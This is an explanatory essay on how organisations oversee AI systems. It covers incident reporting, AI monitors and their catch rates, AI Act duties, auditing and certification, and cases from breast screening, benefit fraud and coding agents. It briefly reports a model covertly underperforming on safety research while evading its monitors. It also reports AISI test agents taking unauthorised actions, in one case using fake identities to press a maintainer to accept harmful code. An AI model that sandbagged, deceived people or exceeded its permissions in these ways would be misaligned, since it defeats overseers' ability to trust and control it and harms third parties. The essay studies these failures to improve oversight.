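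An indicator loses its value when people start trying to improve the number itself. The safety researcher Carl Macrae calls a related problem "performative production", where an organisation focuses on narrow public measures that don't represent the system's safety. For example, if managers earn a bonus for going a year without suspending the scan system, they may look for reasons not to count a missed cancer.

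### Reporting without punishment

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn other airlines.

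Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns. The FAA generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, although this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots can be frank partly because NASA can't take away their licences.

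People who oversee AI systems often have no such protection. Grigorev published an account of his lost database, but an employee who approved the same command might keep quiet for fear of losing their job. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures. The voluntary AI Incident Database collects reports but lacks the authority and coverage to substitute for one.

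Staff reports can reveal new kinds of failure, but they are a poor measure of how common those failures are. If the number of reports doubles, the system may have become worse, or staff may have become more willing to report problems. Someone also has to read the reports. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) uses the term "learning lag" for operations outpacing an organisation's ability to analyse them and learn. For example, if staff send in 20 reports a week and the safety team can investigate 12, more than 400 will go uninvestigated in a year.

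### AI systems as monitors

People can read only a sample of the records, but an AI monitor can read them all. Suppose a bank's chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month. An AI monitor flags 1,000 of them, and staff read those and find 40 harmful answers. The bank might conclude that the monitor works well.

Staff then read 1,000 random conversations that the monitor did not flag and find two more harmful answers. That suggests about 98 among the 49,000 unflagged conversations, so the monitor caught only about 40 of 138, or 29%. Because this estimate relies on only two harmful answers, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 77%. Without the second sample, the bank could not have estimated the catch rate.

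As with human reviewers, adding a second monitor helps only as far as the two make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of errors, the share that both miss is

0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the monitors always miss the same errors.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
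| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Two copies of the same model with the same instructions will probably be near the bottom of the table. Monitors from different companies should do better, and so should a model paired with a fixed rule, though two models trained on similar data could still miss the same errors. The bank can measure this overlap by planting 200 errors and counting how many both monitors miss.

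Errors that people plant may not resemble the ones a capable model makes. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly failed to catch one of its models covertly doing worse work on some safety research. An organisation therefore shouldn't let AI monitors replace the random sample that people read.

### What European law will require

The AI Act will require much of this for high-risk systems once the postponed rules apply. As Shojaei and colleagues explain, a provider must have a written plan for monitoring its system on the market and must collect data on the system's performance. It must report serious incidents to the authorities, investigate them and correct the cause. It must also preserve the system as it was at the time of the incident so that investigators can still examine it. The deployer has a separate duty to monitor the system.

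Placing the main duty on the provider makes sense because it can pool results from hundreds of hospitals, while one hospital would need years to collect enough for an answer. But the provider has a commercial reason to find few problems. It also depends on hospitals to send their data, and they may not bother if they hear nothing back.

Shojaei and colleagues found that EU medical-device law makes manufacturers report a statistically significant increase in incidents that aren't serious, but the AI Act has no such rule. The maker of the scan system would therefore have to report a doubling in blurred results, while the maker of a hiring system would not have to report a doubling in small errors, only a serious incident that followed. The analysis covers a single medical system and predates the postponement, but the comparison between the two laws doesn't depend on when they take effect.

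### What an independent auditor needs

A provider that runs its own monitoring chooses the samples, sets the thresholds and writes the report. An outside auditor can check those choices, but only with enough access, competence, independence and power.

Even long published reports are a poor substitute for access. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains why Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, should let in outside evaluators. Anthropic's own reports already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Amodei, quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An auditor of the scan system would need the raw logs and the right to draw a fresh random sample, because the rule of three would not apply if the provider picked the 3,000 scans.

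Competence may be harder to supply, because the same auditor would have to understand MRI scans, statistics and the software. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 435 AI auditing tools, based partly on interviews with 35 practitioners, which found that many tools help with evaluation but do too little to turn findings into accountability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's plan for regulation, in which the institutions that would assess companies, the measurement methods and the thresholds are far less developed than the proposal to override state laws.

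Certifiers paid by the companies they assess are under pressure to approve them. If a certifier has ten equally large clients and refuses one a certificate, it may lose a tenth of its income to a more lenient competitor. A regulator could reduce this pressure by collecting the fee and assigning the certifier. Public funding wouldn't guarantee independence either, since the Ministry of Defence hired the adviser that supported signing off the Nimrod's safety case. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recommend that certifiers disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and that someone regularly compare their decisions. For example, a regulator could give three certifiers the same flawed system and see which approve it.

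An audit changes little unless a bad result has consequences. A regulator can stop a company from selling a system, and customers can refuse to buy it. SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how service companies protect customer data, became nearly compulsory because large buyers began to demand it from suppliers.

### The case for certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want AI to follow the example of SOC 2. They start from economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If buyers can't tell a good used car from a bad one, they won't pay extra for the good one, so its owner has little reason to sell. Likewise, a hospital can't tell a carefully monitored scan system from a carelessly monitored one if both are marketed the same way. Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve this, because a company that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and lawyers, while a company that says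 little avoids that risk.

An independent certificate would let careful companies prove their quality. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing instruments, including the AI Act and several standards, and found that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. They propose several levels of certificate. The lowest would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already have, and higher levels would require stronger proof of good results in use.

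The levels are practical, but they risk letting other benefits make up for poor safety. One of the models for the scheme is LEED, which rates green buildings and lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A hospital shouldn't accept a higher rate of missed cancers in exchange for shorter waiting times, so the scheme would need a minimum for safety that no benefit could offset. The proposal includes a floor for risk but leaves out the difficult part, which is setting the figure.

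Papakonstantinou and colleagues also concede that buyers may ignore the certificate and choose on price and convenience. They want purchasing rules, investors and insurers to take certification into account, and they see it as an addition to regulation. Connecticut has begun to try this approach with a pilot programme, signed into law in June 2026, for independent organisations that check whether AI systems meet goals set by the state.

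### Amodei's proposal and regulatory capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a law for developers of frontier AI. Three of its five principles concern checks by or for outsiders: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. The other two principles would limit the speed of AI development.

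Under Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, developers should engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, which leaves the company to choose who examines it. In the November proposal, Amodei suggested that the government should have the authority to block training or releases, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). This goes further because a company could not ignore a ban as it could an evaluator's criticism.

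David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. He argued that the requirements are fixed costs, which are manageable for a large lab with one family of models but not for the many small, customised models that businesses use. If an audit cost $3 million, it would take 0.03% of a large lab's $10 billion in annual sales but half of a startup's $6 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) made the same point about certification in July, noting that the largest labs already have the lawyers and security teams for it.

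Fortune (2026) answered an earlier version of the charge by pointing out that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, but small companies can still disappear from a thriving industry. A better answer is to make the audit duty depend on what a model can do, so that a firm adapting a small model to sort invoices never needs the $3 million audit. Size alone would be a poor test because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

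Sacks's objection is about who can afford to follow the rules. Papakonstantinou and colleagues worry about a different kind of capture, in which companies influence the certifiers who inspect them. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI similarly says in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that regulation "should never come from industry" because regulators must be separate from the companies they regulate. Amodei's company would have to follow the rules he proposes, but it could gain if they slowed its rivals. That conflict of interest is a reason for others to write the details, but it doesn't make outside audits a bad idea.

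A bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026 proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Congress had passed neither measure by early December. Stanton (2026) expects more action after Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may resist (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

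In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also writes that a company that follows the rules should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. This liability gives the company a reason to want an auditor who finds faults before they harm a patient. If an audit certificate protected it from lawsuits, it would instead want the auditor least likely to find anything.

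## Which checks to take from people and which to leave with them

Audits, guards and safety cases all cost money and all miss some failures, so an organisation still has to decide which checks to give people. The procedure below combines research on human oversight and safety engineering. No regulator has adopted it, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It applies to one check at a time, because the same system may need a person for one check and a program for another.

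| Question | What counts as a yes |
|---|---|
| Can the person check the output independently? | They have evidence that doesn't come from the system, such as the original documents or a different test |
| Do they have time? | They can finish before the last moment when stepping in still works |
| Can they handle the volume? | The checks leave them spare time even on the busiest day |
| Do they catch enough errors? | A test with known errors shows the catch rate that the possible harm calls for |
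| Can anyone specify the required property? | A program can test each output against a rule, or people can measure the system's error rate against known outcomes |
| Can someone undo the action? | Staff have rehearsed undoing it, fast enough to prevent lasting harm |

A person can be the main protection only if the answers to the first four questions are all yes.

Combining the answers about the person with the answer about the specification gives four situations:

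| | People can specify the property | Nobody can specify the property |
|---|---|---|
| A person can check the output | Automate the routine checks and give people the exceptions | Leave the decision with a person and keep measuring their catch rate |
| A person can't check the output | Rely on proofs, guards or measured error rates, and have people write and review the requirements | Narrow the use, slow it down or don't deploy the system |

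When a check has to happen depends on whether someone can undo the action. If a mistake is easy to reverse, reviewing a sample of actions and hearing appeals afterwards may be enough. Otherwise the check has to come first, whoever or whatever performs it.

In the bottom right corner, neither people nor rules can do the checking. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to negotiate the purchase of a rival by exchanging offers with the rival's agent every few seconds. The directors can't judge offers at that speed, and no rule defines a good deal. They could narrow the agent's job to agreeing delivery dates within a fixed range, which a rule can cover, or slow it to one offer a day so that they can discuss each one. If neither version is worth having, they should negotiate the deal themselves.

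Refusing to deploy a system isn't automatically the safe choice, since the company's directors might be poor negotiators.

### Reading mammograms

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram from the national screening programme. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

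*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the double-reading group (61,248 compared with 109,692). Radiologists with AI found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, under double reading, and did not raise significantly more false alarms.

An AI that helps radiologists find more cancers could still lead them to miss the dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. They narrowly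 rule out an increase of 20% or more, as the trial aimed to do, but don't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for double reading, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Some of the 76 extra cancers may be overdiagnoses, meaning they would never have caused harm.

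Under the procedure, a radiologist in breast screening has the image and doesn't have to decide within seconds. Volume is a problem, at least in Britain, where *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) puts the shortage of clinical radiologists at 30%. The catch rate is also a problem, since two Swedish radiologists together missed about a quarter of cancers. Nobody can write down a rule for what cancer looks like, but researchers can measure the error rate by counting the cancers that appear later. That is enough to take most routine second readings away from people.

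The evidence covers a particular AI product in a particular workflow, and a different arrangement did worse. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, human second readers' final decisions were 80.8% accurate when an AI had read the mammogram first and 85.0% accurate when a radiologist had. That AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did, and the sample contained far more cancers than normal screening would.

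MASAI also kept at least one radiologist for every mammogram, so it doesn't support removing both. Other studies go further:

- *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 0.98).
- Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study in which radiologists would read only the scans that AI rated high-risk. This could cut their reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.
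- *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* models British screening and finds that replacing both readers with AI is very likely the most cost-effective choice.

These are reasons to run a trial without a human reader. The Norwegian study used old scans, so it can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the cases an AI had picked for them. The cost model is only as reliable as the accuracy figures it uses. Researchers have already run such a trial for a narrower task. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a system that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease.

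Keeping a human veto has drawbacks as well as benefits. Warren and colleagues had an AI replace the second reader on old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Pairs of human readers then settled disagreements, and at one centre they also reviewed every recall that both readers had agreed on. Overall, this arrangement did no worse than two human readers.

The pairs cancelled roughly 3,900 needless recalls. They also overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer or whose cancer came to light over the next three years or so. Ordinary screening had missed 80 of those cancers the first time. The pairs sometimes had good reason to doubt the AI, because in 36 of the 84 cases that the researchers could check, it had marked the wrong place. (Google made the AI, and Google staff are among the study's authors.)

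When the AI suspects cancer and the radiologists see nothing, a different test may be more useful than another look at the same picture. The ScreenTrustMRI trial, described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, invited women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high among women who had the scan. Hospitals don't have enough MRI staff and machines to scan everyone, but they might manage it for 7% of women.

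### A benefit-fraud flag

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that picks which claims to review for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people. The department says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

A caseworker can check a flag independently if she has payslips, bank statements and the claimant's explanation as well as the model's score. She also has time to do so if payments continue during the review. Nobody can specify dishonesty well enough for a program to test it, but a program can test some of the facts behind a suspicion, such as whether the claimant still has a job in Britain. Software can therefore choose claims for review and look up those facts, but a person should decide whether the claimant did anything wrong.

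In a crackdown on Child Benefit fraud, HMRC, the British tax authority, stopped payments because of data that wrongly indicated families had emigrated. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) reports that this affected 23,000 families and that HMRC had dropped a check against payroll records because it lacked experienced staff. A parent still receiving a British salary had probably not moved abroad, and HMRC runs the payroll tax system, so a program could probably have done much of that check.

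The National Audit Office examined the scheme and thought HMRC was right to look for new methods (Civil Service World, *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, 2026). An agency that can't staff the check needs to automate it or stop acting on the flags, whether or not the data came from an AI.

An agency shouldn't treat a wrong decision as fully reversible, because it can repay a benefit but can't undo an eviction. Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026) reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has cancelled almost 200 fraud penalties from 2023 to 2025 because of procedural errors and insufficient evidence. The claimants got their money back, but had gone without it in the meantime.

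Under Green's burden of proof, the agency would have to measure how often its caseworkers clear honest claimants before it could offer their review as a safeguard. It should also have them review a random sample of claims to find out whether the model picks problem claims better than chance and whether it flags some groups unfairly.

In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those suspicions proved right, and how the results differed between groups. The department replied that it doesn't use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, so it gave no figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The department will need similar figures for the model that selects claims for review.

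An agency needs this evidence even when it has tried to build a fair system. Amsterdam's Smart Check system used 15 pieces of data to pick welfare applications for an employee to investigate, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city followed the standard advice on responsible AI. It corrected an ethnic bias found in early tests, chose an explainable method and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. In the pilot, the system was still biased and did no better than caseworkers. An agency should find such problems in a pilot, as Amsterdam did.

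### A coding agent

A single answer for a coding agent would be either too strict or too loose, because it edits a text file one minute and may delete a database the next. The procedure gives different answers for different actions:

| Action | Main protection | What is left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Edit files in a project | Automated tests, and saved copies of earlier versions | Review the finished change |
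| Run an unfamiliar command | An isolated environment and an automatic classifier | Say what the request was meant to cover |
| Delete customer data | Deletion protection, and a backup the agent can't reach | Inspect the list of what will go, then lift the protection |
| Offer code to another project | Limits on which sites the agent can contact | The project's maintainer accepts or refuses it |

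File edits are usually easy to undo, so the user can review them in one batch. Unfamiliar commands come too fast for a person to check, so software should check for dangerous ones, and the agent should ask the user only what the request covered.

Deleting customer data is rare enough that an engineer can spend ten minutes on the list, and the backup protects the data if she still makes Grigorev's mistake.

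### What people notice that nobody specified

In July 2026, a person stopped an AI agent from doing something that nobody had written a rule against. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, was testing agents on a cybersecurity challenge. It had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 of 122 runs in which agents took unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of harm outside the test.

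AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. A guard can't enforce a limit nobody thought of, but a maintainer can reject code because something about it seems wrong. Project maintainers are also better placed than the user at an approval prompt, because they can read the code itself, take a week over it and say no, and they gain nothing if the agent finishes its task. Neely (2026) similarly concludes in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* that approvers need information from somewhere other than the agent's own account.

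However, one refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would catch code like this, and another maintainer might have accepted it. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. AISI is now adding tighter network limits and monitoring that can block actions while a test runs. The incident supports keeping the maintainer's check, but not relying on it alone.

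People are also needed to hear appeals, which Manheim and Homewood class as oversight that remedies mistakes after they happen. Suppose travel records show that a mother left Britain and never returned. She can explain that she flew out for a funeral and came home by ferry, a trip that no database may have recorded. An official can accept an explanation that the designers never anticipated. If fifty parents tell similar stories, the official can also question the data for everyone, provided she has the authority.

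Choices about what matters should also stay with people. The human pairs in the London study cancelled about 40 needless recalls for each of the 93 women on whom they wrongly overruled the AI. Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how one weighs weeks of fear for many women against a later diagnosis for one. A program can apply any ratio it is given, but it can't answer to the women affected the way a health minister can, since voters can remove the minister.

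Value choices are safer when an accountable body makes them in public and in advance than when each reviewer applies their own values to each case. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, some participants overrode a fair AI to favour German applicants. It is also safer if reviewers who think the result is wrong in a particular case give reasons that others can examine.

People can handle appeals and make value choices without approving every output, but they need to see some ordinary work to notice the unexpected. That is a reason to keep the random sample even where the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do.

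### Where the judgement goes

Formal mechanisms mostly move human judgement rather than remove it, because people still have to write the requirements, decide whether the evidence is good enough and investigate failures. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight covers single outputs. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns, often in data collected over days or weeks, and redesign or retrain the system. In compliance oversight, they enforce laws and contracts.

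People have more time for this kind of work. When researchers installed Google's mammography AI at 12 British screening sites, the data differed from what they had used before, so they had to reset the threshold at which the AI recommends recalling a patient (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). A hospital can spend a month choosing that threshold and consult radiologists, statisticians and patients, but a radiologist with a hundred mammograms to read that day can't do the same for each one.

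But having more time doesn't help people who lack expertise. Manheim and Homewood argue that overseers generally need to understand a system's inputs, outputs and components, how these interact and how the system responds to change. Auditors can find errors in old logs only if they can work out what happened. Expertise may also become scarcer, since an arrangement like MASAI's leaves radiologists 44% fewer readings to learn from.

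A bad judgement also does more damage at this level. A radiologist who misreads an image harms one woman, while a committee that sets the threshold too high can delay diagnoses at every hospital that uses it, until somebody notices.

Interested parties can also influence these decisions more easily than they could influence thousands of separate reviews. Manheim and Homewood note that the AI Act leaves standards bodies to define what makes human oversight meaningful. A company with a product to sell can afford to send engineers to standards meetings for years, which a benefit claimant can't. People who are consulted can still be overruled, as when Amsterdam went ahead with its pilot despite clear objections from welfare recipients.

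These objections mean that an organisation can't assume its slower judgements are sound. The people who make those judgements need the knowledge to understand the evidence and the power to say no, and the people affected need a vote or a right of appeal. The objections don't justify having a person approve every output, because a hurried reviewer also needs expertise and answers to a boss.

A sound judgement can go out of date. AISI had the expertise and time to consider whether its test agents should have open internet access, and with earlier models it judged the risk acceptable. It admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It might have helped if permission to use the internet had lapsed with each new model, because somebody would then have had to argue for it again before the July tests.
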